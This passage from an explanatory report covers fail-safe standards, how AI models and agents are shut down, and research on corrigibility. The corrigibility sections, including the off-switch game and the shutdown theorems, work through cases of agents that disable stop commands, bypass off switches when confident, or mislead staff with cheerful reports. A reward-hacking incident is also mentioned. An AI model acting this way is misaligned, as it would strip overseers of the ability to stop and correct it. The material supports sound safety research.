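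A buyer could use the standard without waiting for a certificate. If a town council licensing delivery robots wrote a contract that only required compliance with IEEE 7009, its inspector would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the standard has to leave that open. The council could add its own test, requiring the robot to stop within one metre on wet paving after a brake sensor freezes, with no failures in 300 trials chosen by its inspector. At ten minutes each, the trials would take 50 hours, and passing them all would support a failure rate below 1 in 100 for that fault on that surface.

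The council would also need a rule for retesting after updates. It might require all 300 trials again after any change to the braking software, and a smaller sample after other changes. The smaller sample could catch an obvious new problem but would not support the original figure. With 30 clean trials, the upper bound for the new version is 10 percent.

### Research citations

Researchers were citing P7009 years before the standard existed. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, lists the project in its references, along with P7000, P7007 and P7008. Fisher and colleagues included it in their table of relevant standards that same year. These citations show that people knew about the project, but they cannot show that the finished text was useful.

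Citations of the published standard are harder to find. One search of the preprint server arXiv for work since July 2024 found only the June 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues. It missed the Safe-ROS paper, which also refers to the standard, so there may well be others.

The workshop report mentions IEEE 7009 only once, as "initial guidance" in a passage on how to convince regulators. It does not apply the standard to any of its 11 case studies, and the standard does not appear in its comparison of their regulatory settings, methods of checking and remaining problems. The report also concludes that existing standards in general fit adaptive and learning systems poorly, and it does not exempt IEEE 7009.

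These citations are also not independent. Michael Fisher, Farrell and Luckcuck all contributed to both the workshop and the P7009 progress report by Farrell and colleagues. Farrell wrote the Safe-ROS paper with two people who attended the workshop. People familiar with the project evidently think the standard is worth mentioning. It would be better evidence of the standard's usefulness if a team with no connection to the working group designed a machine to the standard and described which requirements changed the design.

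### Other standards and guidance

A manufacturer that wants help making an autonomous machine safe has several alternatives to IEEE 7009. They overlap, but each has a different starting point.

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, centres on a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It prompts developers to consider a long list of possible problems and to keep checking after launch whether the argument still holds. It also calls for an independent assessment of the safety case. UL 4600 is much broader than IEEE 7009 because fail-safe responses are only one part of the safety case.

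ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, distinguishes three relationships between AI and safety functions: AI that carries out a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The Safe-ROS robot is an example of the second if an AI system drives it. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements that a product could comply with.

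ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers *controllability*, the ability of a person or another system to intervene in the operation of an AI system. It addresses whether an operator can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer. These questions are relevant to the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's remote staff were overloaded. TS 8200 is probably closer than IEEE 7009 to the stop button in Article 14, while IEEE 7009 is closer to the fail-safe plans in Article 15.

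The University of York's guidance on the *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE) reached version 1.1 in July 2026. It explains how to build a safety case in stages. Developers first define where and how the machine will operate, and later stages cover hazardous failures and what happens when the machine leaves its intended conditions. SACE is not a formal standard, but it is more helpful than a list of requirements for a team that doesn't know how to organise its evidence.

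These documents can complement one another. The maker of the delivery robot might use SACE to build its overall argument, IEEE 7009 to design the fail-safe responses, and IEC 61508 to set a level for the emergency stop. For a small company, however, reading and reconciling them could cost more than the extra brake sensor.

### General requirements and objective criteria

John McDermid of the University of York and colleagues criticise generic frameworks because they lack objective criteria for compliance. The objection applies to a requirement such as "the developer shall reduce the risk after a failure to an acceptable level". One inspector might accept an injury every 50 million hours, and another might demand a rate ten times lower. Both could defend their decisions, and a manufacturer could look for the more lenient inspector. The dropped scale might have helped if the working group had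 been able to define it precisely.

SACE, whose first version McDermid co-wrote, has a similar problem. It sets out the arguments a safety case must contain, but somebody must still judge whether they are convincing. The Cruise crash shows why this matters. A safety case could have contained a sensible argument for clearing the lane after a side impact without anyone noticing that it depended on nobody being under the car.

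The case for general requirements is that no single stopping distance or failure rate would suit every machine. Numbers can also become outdated during the ten years a standard stays active. Makers of new kinds of machine, such as household robots, can use a general standard long before a specialist committee has written anything for them.

A general standard can avoid some of the vagueness by requiring developers to list the failures they have considered, choose a safe state for each one, set a maximum failure rate and publish the tests that support it. An inspector can then check objectively whether the machine meets the developer's own figures, even though the standard contains none. The developer may still choose figures that are easy to meet. Preventing this requires someone who can refuse the machine and has seen what other manufacturers can achieve, such as a regulator, an insurer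 or a town council.

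## Stopping a widely used AI model

Stopping a delivery robot means halting one machine. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind popular chatbots, is a very large file of numbers called *weights*, and thousands of computers can run copies of it at the same time. Some copies answer questions, while others work as *agents*, programs in which the model chooses and carries out actions such as editing files or sending email. Even if every copy follows a stop command, it isn't obvious what stopping "the model" would mean.

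### Whether IEEE 7009 covers software

The published scope of IEEE 7009 does not require a system to have a physical body. IEEE's 2017 authorization request concerned malfunctioning systems that can "disadvantage and harm" people, and "disadvantage" covers more than physical injury. It would include a credit-scoring program that wrongly causes a bank to reject a loan, an example of harmful software failure from the GlobalSpec catalogue's description of IEEE 7001.

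IEEE 7001, the transparency standard in the same series, more explicitly includes "both physical and non-physical systems", and IEEE (2022) gives chatbots and medical diagnosis systems as examples of the non-physical kind. One could argue that the IEEE 7009 working group would also have mentioned software if it had wanted to include it. But the Computer Society's software committee co-sponsored IEEE 7009, and IEEE SSIT advertised Wallace's lecture as dealing with AI-powered systems in general. The causes of failure that Farrell and colleagues discuss in their progress report also apply to software, since an agent can have outdated information about a company's files just as a robot can have an outdated map.

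IEEE 7009 probably covers software agents. It is less clear whether it covers a model on its own, because the standard is about systems and a model is only a component. Model weights do nothing until a system runs them, and a chatbot that only answers questions has little opportunity to act on its own decisions. The standard should be useful to a company that builds an agent for hospitals, but it is probably much less useful to a developer deciding whether to withdraw a model from every hospital at once.

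### Four meanings of "shutdown"

People use "shutdown" for at least four different actions.

| What ends | Who can end it | What keeps running | Harm the stop may cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The user, the company running the agent, or an automatic monitor | The agent's other tasks and any work it has passed to other agents | Half-finished work |
| An agent's permissions | The owner of the accounts and systems it uses | The agent itself, with any permissions it has elsewhere | The agent cannot repair what it left unfinished |
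| Public access to the model | The developer and the cloud companies that host it | The developer's internal use and copies on other people's computers | Every service that depends on the model fails at once |
| Training, or the weights themselves | The developer, or for training also the data centre's operator | Finished versions, backups and stolen copies | Lost work and, after deletion, lost evidence |

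Ending a single task is the closest equivalent to pressing a robot's stop button, but it may not stop work that the agent has delegated. If the agent has asked five others to search for files, they will carry on unless the system has kept a list of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on large groups of interacting agents, therefore calls for reliable tracking of every process that an agent starts or delegates. It also recommends a safe way to resume work after an unnecessary interruption.

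*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. It advises developers to place the stop mechanism outside the model's own reasoning and to offer a range of interventions, from slowing the agent down to ending it. Robot designers already work with a similar range, but reversal is a more unusual requirement. It is often possible in software, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup, but some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read. The document assigns responsibility for undoing an agent's effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment in which it runs.

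An agent also needs a way to check that a stop command is genuine, because the web pages and documents it reads could contain text ordering it to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning recorded agent tasks into shutdown tests, lets the agent check a digital signature on the request. Without a check of this kind, an outsider who can email a hospital's agent might be able to halt it.

An organization can withdraw an agent's permissions without help from the developer or cooperation from the agent. A hospital's IT department, for example, can disable the agent's account. The nearest software equivalent to the railway air brake is a permission that expires unless a monitoring system keeps renewing it. If that system crashes, the agent loses access.

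How long each permission lasts matters, because many computer systems accept a valid credential until it expires, even if the owner has cancelled it in the meantime. An agent that changes ten records a second and holds a 15-minute credential could make this many changes after cancellation:

10 × 60 × 15 = 9,000

A one-minute credential reduces the number to 600, but a two-minute fault in the renewal service would then stop every healthy agent in the hospital.

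Ending public access affects far more people. It resembles the San Francisco power cut, in which one cause stopped a whole fleet of robotaxis. Customers can switch to another model only if that model's provider has spare capacity. Suppose three companies handle 50, 30 and 20 percent of all requests, and each can handle a quarter more than its usual load. If the largest company withdraws its model, the other two can take on 7.5 and 5 percent of all requests, which leaves three quarters of the displaced requests unanswered.

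A developer can reduce this harm by withdrawing the model in stages. It might first disable the dangerous function, then refuse new customers, and give hospitals a day to change over. Staging is a poor choice if the danger is immediate, because a model that is helping someone attack a power grid may do more damage in that day than a sudden withdrawal would.

Halting training is usually the least harmful of the four. A model in training normally serves no customers, so, like a train, it is safe when stopped. Developers also save copies of the weights at regular intervals, so they can return to an earlier copy.

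According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026. It had discovered reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the intended task. In April the company froze some of the environments in which its models learn by trial and error. It disclosed both events only in August. These events show that a leading developer can interrupt its own training, but also that outsiders may not hear about it for months.

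Deleting the weights is more final, but not necessarily more effective. It doesn't affect any stolen copies, and it prevents investigators from studying what went wrong. Keeping one copy offline under strict security preserves the evidence but leaves a small risk of theft.

### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they cannot later send a signal to those copies. A developer can take the file off its website, but people who already have it can still share it. If 100,000 people hold copies and 99 percent of them delete theirs, 1,000 copies remain, and any one of those is enough to supply another 100,000 users.

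Organizations can still stop some uses of a model. A hospital can end an agent's task or cancel its account, whichever model the agent uses, and a cloud company can turn off a customer's machines. These measures protect particular places and systems, but they don't help against a person who runs the model on a private computer to write malicious software, because that person controls whether it runs.

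For open weights, the main safety decision therefore has to come before release. A developer could offer the model through its own servers for six months and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. This is sensible but gives limited assurance, because customers use the model with its safeguards in place, while someone who has the weights can train the safeguards away.

Open release also has a safety advantage. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model will not suddenly lose its agent because a company abroad has withdrawn the model. But the company also cannot recall the hospital's copy, so the case for publishing weights is strongest for models that are unlikely to need a recall.

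### Halting an agent that is moving hospital records

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to move 400,000 patient records from an old computer system to a new one, and somebody stops the agent halfway through. The agent works in batches of 50 records, which take about a minute each. It copies each record, compares the copy with the original, and then updates the index staff use to see which system to open.

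An abrupt stop could leave up to 50 records in an uncertain state. Within a single database this would be a minor problem, because databases group related changes into a *transaction*, which either takes effect completely or not at all. Two separate systems have no shared transaction unless somebody builds one, so the order of the steps matters. If the agent deletes each original before checking the copy, an abrupt stop may leave a patient with no usable record. If it keeps the originals and changes the index last, the worst result is a spare, incomplete copy that nobody opens. This second design is fail-safe in the old sense, because it protects patients even if nothing detects the stop.

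The agent could instead finish the current batch, the software counterpart of a controlled (category 1) stop. Whether that is wise depends on why somebody stopped it. After an abrupt stop, staff know which 50 records are doubtful and can check them by hand. At ten minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours. After a completed batch, all 50 records look finished, including any that are wrong. If a fraction q of them contain an error that nobody notices, and each such error does as much harm as k hand checks cost, finishing is better only when

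q × k < 1

A penicillin allergy missing from a record might easily be 200 times as bad as having to do a check. If so, finishing makes sense only if fewer than one record in 200 is likely to be wrong. The agent should finish when the hospital pauses it for routine maintenance, and stop at once when a monitor finds corrupted records.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, sets a stricter rule. In its example of an interruption, a safe agent makes no further changes, holds or cancels pending operations, saves its place, reports that it has paused and waits for explicit confirmation before resuming. An agent that finished its batch would fail this test. The stricter rule is easier to check, and it prevents an agent from treating a week of work as one "current transaction". A hospital can follow it and still avoid half-moved records if a small conventional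 program, similar to the separate safety system in the Safe-ROS robot, completes or undoes the batch.

A separate program is also necessary because the agent can be relied on to clean up only in the mildest kind of stop. It cannot write to either system if the hospital has cancelled the agent's account, and it cannot choose its next action if the developer has ended public access to the model.

The hospital might then hand the job to a weaker model or to people. A weaker model from the same developer may be withdrawn at the same time, so the replacement should come from another company, and the hospital has to test it in advance. The replacement may also make more mistakes. If it made one undetected error in every 500 records instead of one in 5,000, the remaining 200,000 records would contain 400 errors instead of 40.

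People can realistically take over only the urgent part of the job. Checking every record at five minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. But if 600 patients have appointments the next day, ten people working five hours each can check those patients' records.

The best response for the rest is probably to wait, because the old system still works and nobody needs the move to finish that night. In a reasonable safe state, both systems would be readable, the index would be correct and no transfers would be in progress. The hospital could also send everyone back to the old system, but it would first have to copy back any prescriptions doctors entered in the new one since the move began.

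Some medical AI systems do not need such a plan. One case study in Farrell and colleagues' workshop report is DAISY, a prototype that helps with triage in emergency departments. It suggests possible diagnoses and tests but leaves the final judgement to clinicians. If DAISY stops, clinicians can still assess patients, as long as the department has not cut staff assuming the system would always be available.

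### California's vetoed shutdown requirement

California came close to making a shutdown capability mandatory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required developers to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training the largest models. It would initially have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them.

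A full shutdown meant no longer training the model, and no longer running the model or its derivatives where the developer controlled them. This covered the developer's internal use as well as public access, but did not require deleting the weights. Developers also had to describe the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown.

The bill required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It gave no method for weighing that risk, so one developer could have given a hospital two days' notice and another none.

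The shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control, which largely excluded open weights. A company could have met it while 100,000 copies of its model ran elsewhere. Other clauses partly addressed this by requiring developers to assess a model before release and withhold it if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. The smallest cluster in the bill's definition could perform 10²⁰ calculations a second, so it would have needed at least 11.6 days to reach the training threshold, which leaves time to intervene. Running a trained model takes far fewer machines, so it would normally have fallen outside the clause.

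Before the bill was final, a Meta executive wrote to lawmakers that it would jeopardize open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). IEEE published IEEE 7009 that summer, about eight weeks before the legislature passed the bill. The standard would have answered only part of the complaint, since it might have helped a developer plan an orderly stop but could hardly have settled when a model's risk becomes unreasonable.

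Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes the fight over the bill partly to possible misrepresentations of its text and partly to real disagreements about how to regulate technology.

### Commitments and laws since 2025

The state laws that followed were milder. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. Under this approach, developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. An incident report may convince a regulator that a model should be stopped, but it does not give the regulator the power to stop it. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or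 recall a general-purpose model. US federal legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

Developers' own rules for stopping a system are uneven. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires teams to describe how they would roll a system back and turn features off, and how long each step would take to reach every place where the system runs. That time is useful because an inspector can measure it, like a robot's stopping distance. *The Law of Stop* describes Microsoft's discussion of interruption as more explicit than that of three other frameworks, but still incomplete.

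The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a clearer provision for withdrawing a model. If temporary measures could not adequately reduce the risk from a model, the company would replace it with a less capable one, and if the problem was the security of the weights, it would delete them. Replacing the model is a form of graceful degradation. But the provision was a company's promise about its own conduct, and Anthropic has since revised the policy.

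On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Any of these might lead a company to stop a model, but the company would still make the decision. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

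Amodei wants governments to have more power than this. The June essay compares AI models to aircraft and proposes that authorities be able to have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model fails to meet high safety standards. The power would apply to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. As Stanton quotes the essay, the government should be able to block commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk. A defined administrative process would guard against secretive or arbitrary decisions. The power would apply to individual models. Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then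 build powerful AI first.

Extending the power to stop a model to cover its training makes sense, because stopping it then harms few people outside the company. Withdrawing a model after release is much harder. A government that orders the withdrawal of a model hospitals depend on must also deal with records that are only partly transferred, and the order may achieve very little once the weights are public.

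Anthropic has taken voluntary steps in the same direction. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. They set the company back, which makes them more credible than a statement of principle. But they all postpone something that has not started, so they provide no evidence about how well the company could withdraw a model that millions of people already use.

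According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), people outside Anthropic have responded coolly to Amodei's plan. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed.

SB 1047 did not cite IEEE 7009, but it did include an instruction to consider guidance from several named bodies and "other reputable standard-setting organizations", which could well have included IEEE. The accord, Amodei's proposals and the developers' frameworks do not appear to cite the standard either. Their drafters may think of it as a standard for robots.

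The standard's method of writing specific, checkable requirements could still improve a law on withdrawing models. An invented example might read: "After an order to withdraw a model, the developer shall refuse new tasks within ten minutes, shall keep the model available to listed emergency services for no more than 24 hours, and shall rehearse the withdrawal once a year." A regulator could check every part of that by watching the rehearsal. Lawmakers would still have to choose the 24-hour limit by weighing the danger from the model against the danger from losing it, and for some models the right limit would be zero.

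## Corrigibility and the limits of a fail-safe

The stops described so far depend on the system doing nothing to prevent them. That is a safe assumption for a delivery robot, whose navigation software has no information about its stop button. It is less safe for an AI agent that can read a company's email, use its accounts and write programs, because the agent may be able to work out how people would stop it and interfere.

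Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system must at least:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage
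- preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates other systems

A corrigible agent moving a hospital's patient records would stop when staff told it to, and would report honestly how many records it had damaged. It would warn the staff if the stop command no longer worked, and any agents it delegated work to would obey the same command.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons why a developer may need to correct a system: the developer specified the wrong goal, the system learned the wrong thing from its training, or the developer's preferences changed. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than human values as a whole. People who disagree about what an AI system should do may still agree that someone should be able to correct it.

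### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

A goal that a system can achieve better by continuing to run is enough to make it resist shutdown, even if it has no fear of death. The AI researcher Stuart Russell summarizes this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose the hospital agent's only goal is to score one point for each record it moves, and 200,000 records remain. Disabling the stop command would take as long as moving 100 records. If p is the probability that staff would otherwise stop it now, disabling the command gains the agent 200,000p points on average but uses time in which it could have scored 100. The agent therefore expects a higher score from disabling the command whenever p is above 1 in 2,000.

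Soares and colleagues prove that the obvious remedy, awarding the agent points for stopping, creates a new problem if the award is the wrong size. If the award is 150,000 points, the agent still gains by preventing a shutdown. If it is 250,000, the agent gains by causing one, perhaps by damaging records until the staff react. The agent is indifferent only at 200,000 points, and that number changes with every record the agent moves.

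A technique called utility indifference recalculates the reward for shutting down so that it always equals what the agent expects to gain by continuing. The agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and will not give up any reward merely to change the chance of a press. But Soares and colleagues found two serious flaws in the technique.

One problem is that the agent will make no effort to ensure that software it writes also obeys the stop command. The other is that it has a strange incentive to have the button pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent will score 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because it calculates its score as if nobody will press the button, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads.

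Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* reported little progress in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

### Interruptions during training

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked the narrower question of whether people can interrupt a system while it is learning without teaching it to avoid interruptions. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

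In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. The robot learns that going outside brings less reward, so it stays indoors. The interruptions have changed what it learned, even though it has no plan to avoid being switched off.

In a second example, one course of action earns 1 point per step but passes through a situation where a person may interrupt. Another earns 0.9 points per step and avoids that situation. If each future step counts half as much as the one before, the first is worth 2 points without interruptions and the second 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, the first is worth less than 1.75, and an agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will switch to the second.

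Whether interruptions affect what an agent learns depends on its learning method. The Q-learning algorithm estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. Sarsa, another algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forces it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning that any bias from the interruptions disappears in the long run. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but it becomes so if its calculation uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. They also prove a weaker result, about average performance over time, for an idealized learner that no computer could run.

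These results depend on demanding conditions. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the environment must have a finite number of situations, and the agent must be able to get from any of them to any other. It must also keep trying every action in every situation, which it could not do if every interruption took effect. The agent therefore has to ignore some interruptions, though a smaller share as time passes. Under the schedule for the idealized learner, the share ignored after t steps is about 1/ln t, which is still 7 percent after a million steps. That would be unacceptable in an emergency stop, although a developer might accept it in a simulator.

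The proofs also assume that the designers gave the agent the right reward for its task, whereas Soares and colleagues worried mainly about wrong goals. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the results extend to policy-search methods, which include most reinforcement learning for today's language models. The proofs therefore show that learning doesn't inevitably produce resistance, but they don't rule it out in a particular modern agent.

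### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers agents that have finished training. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley uses "wants" and "prefers" to describe how an agent acts, whether or not it has feelings.

DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero poses no such problem, whatever its goals, because it has no information about its operators' ability to turn it off and no means of stopping them. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that have both the information and the means.

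| Theorem | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | The agent thinks one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and does not mind tampering with the button in itself | If it prefers the button unpressed, it reliably tries to prevent the press. If it prefers the button pressed, it reliably tries to cause the press |
| Second | The agent has consistent preferences and can rank any two outcomes, if only as equally good | If it has many preferences between outcomes of the same length, it will also have many between running for a short time and running for a long time |
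| Third | The agent can also rank any two outcomes, and will sometimes accept less now for more later | It will sometimes give up part of its goal now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more |

"Consistent" here mainly means that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, and that adding another option does not change how it ranks A and B.

Thornley illustrates the second theorem with an agent that discovers facts. It can run for a short or a long time and discover zero to five facts in either case, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. An agent that always prefers more facts can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a preference about how long it runs. By the first theorem, each of those preferences may give the agent a reason to interfere with the button.

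The theorems imply that an agent that never interferes must violate at least one of the conditions. Designers can therefore look for a condition they could remove without making the agent useless. An agent that did not think one step ahead, for example, would be of little use.

The most natural condition to drop is that the agent does not mind tampering with the button. A developer could instead train it to avoid touching the button. Thornley doubts that this would provide real assurance, because "tampering" is a complicated idea and nobody can yet look inside a trained system and confirm that it has learned a general and strong enough aversion to tampering.

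Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this worry is less well supported than it seems. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI agent could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once a person has asked. The request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful. An agent would carry on towards a catastrophe after an urgent warning only if it cared very little about what people want, and Thorstad argues that the theorems do not show that agents would care so little.

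That is a fair criticism of the step from the theorems to catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about smaller harms. An agent that gives some weight to people's requests may still ignore one when its task is nearly finished and it sees no sign of danger, and that could be enough to damage a hospital's records.

Thornley (2025) instead proposes dropping the condition that an agent can rank any two outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between outcomes of the same length, so it would have no preference about when it shuts down. Thorstad recounts that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of roughly this kind to collect coins in simple grid games, where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents chose among the available lengths almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

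Thorstad objects that an agent that chooses at random between a short and a long game can lose a lot. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100, while an agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5. The loss has no upper limit, because the long game's prize can be any size. But it arises only where the agent can influence how long it runs, so a hospital that sets its agent's working hours itself would lose little.

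### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical version of Thorstad's point that a shutdown request carries information. It describes a robot that aims to do what is valuable for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

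Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The other choices are worth:

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0

letting a faultless person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The person allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad, so the robot gains by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

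Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 15 × e = 6 − 12e

This is above 0 as long as e is below 0.5, so the robot should defer to anyone who does better than a coin toss. But suppose it is 95 percent sure that the action is good:

acting at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 15 = 8.75

deferring: 0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 15 × e = 9.5 − 10.25e

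Deferring is now the better choice only if e is below about 0.07. A person who is wrong one time in ten was worth consulting before, but a robot this confident does better, by its own calculation, if it bypasses the switch. If the robot is completely certain, any chance of human error makes bypassing the switch better by that calculation.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, the probability that a person allows an action of value U is

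1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β set to 5, the person allows the good action 88 percent of the time and the bad one 5 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.0 to the unsure robot, which beats 0, but only about 8.3 to the confident one, which falls short of 8.75.

Sometimes the robot is right to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But the figure of 8.75 depends on the robot's own estimate, which could be wrong. If the true probability that the action is good is still 0.6, acting at once is worth nothing, but the robot will do it anyway. The off switch therefore stops protecting people when the robot is confidently wrong, which is when they need it most.

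Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot that is less certain than its evidence justifies defers more readily but does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The kind of uncertainty also matters. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure which drugs produce the most satisfaction and run experiments to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this by making the person's decision the robot's only source of information about what is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself.

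Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, argue that the original game's treatment of human error relies on unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the pattern of people's mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the human and the AI each have private information. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less, so informing the operator better does not necessarily make the system safer.

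### Whether IEEE 7009 reaches this problem

One can argue that conformance with IEEE 7009 says nothing about corrigibility:

1. Fail-safe design treats failures as events, not choices.
2. A failure of corrigibility is a choice by a system that may foresee the intervention.
3. Meeting the standard therefore does not show that a system is corrigible.

#### Are failures always events?

A brake sensor that fails once in 10,000 hours does not fail more often when somebody is about to stop the robot, so engineers can combine safeguards by multiplying probabilities. If each of two independent stop mechanisms fails once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together about once in a million attempts.

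That calculation no longer holds if the system can act against the mechanisms. Suppose an agent disables both on 1 in 100 of the occasions when people want to stop it. The combined failure rate is then at least 1 in 100, however reliable the mechanisms are.

Testing has the same difficulty. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game has a supervisor who is wrong one time in ten. If the robot is 60 percent sure of its proposed action in every trial, it will defer in all 3,000 trials. By the usual rule, an inspector would conclude with 95 percent confidence that it resists less than once in 1,000 attempts. In service, the robot then becomes 95 percent sure of some action and bypasses the switch. No part has broken and nobody has changed the software, but the trials did not include a situation in which the robot expected a better result from resisting.

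*The Law of Stop* finds a similar assumption in the law, which has always dealt with people who resist but has treated machines as inert. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in emissions tests, but the company's managers and engineers were behind the scheme.

The description fits IEEE 7009 less well, because the standard probably covers anomalous behaviour as well as broken parts. It may therefore cover some harmful choices, even if the usual methods for estimating risk do not.

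#### Is a failure of corrigibility always a choice?

The warehouse robot avoids interruptions by staying indoors as a side effect of its training, not because it planned to escape them. This is closer to a software mistake than to disobedience. An agent may also fail to stop because the stop command was ambiguous or never arrived.

*Human Control* (2023) helps to distinguish refusal from ordinary failure by modelling a system's decision to obey separately from the actual shutdown. If a system decided to obey but work it had delegated carried on, that would be an ordinary failure.

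In the model, the system also makes a decision before the person does, and this may influence what the person decides. An agent that gives staff a misleadingly cheerful progress report may never receive a stop command, so it can obey every command it receives and still not be corrigible. Some failures of corrigibility are therefore choices of the kind described in the argument, while others are events that fail-safe design can handle.

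#### What remains of the conclusion

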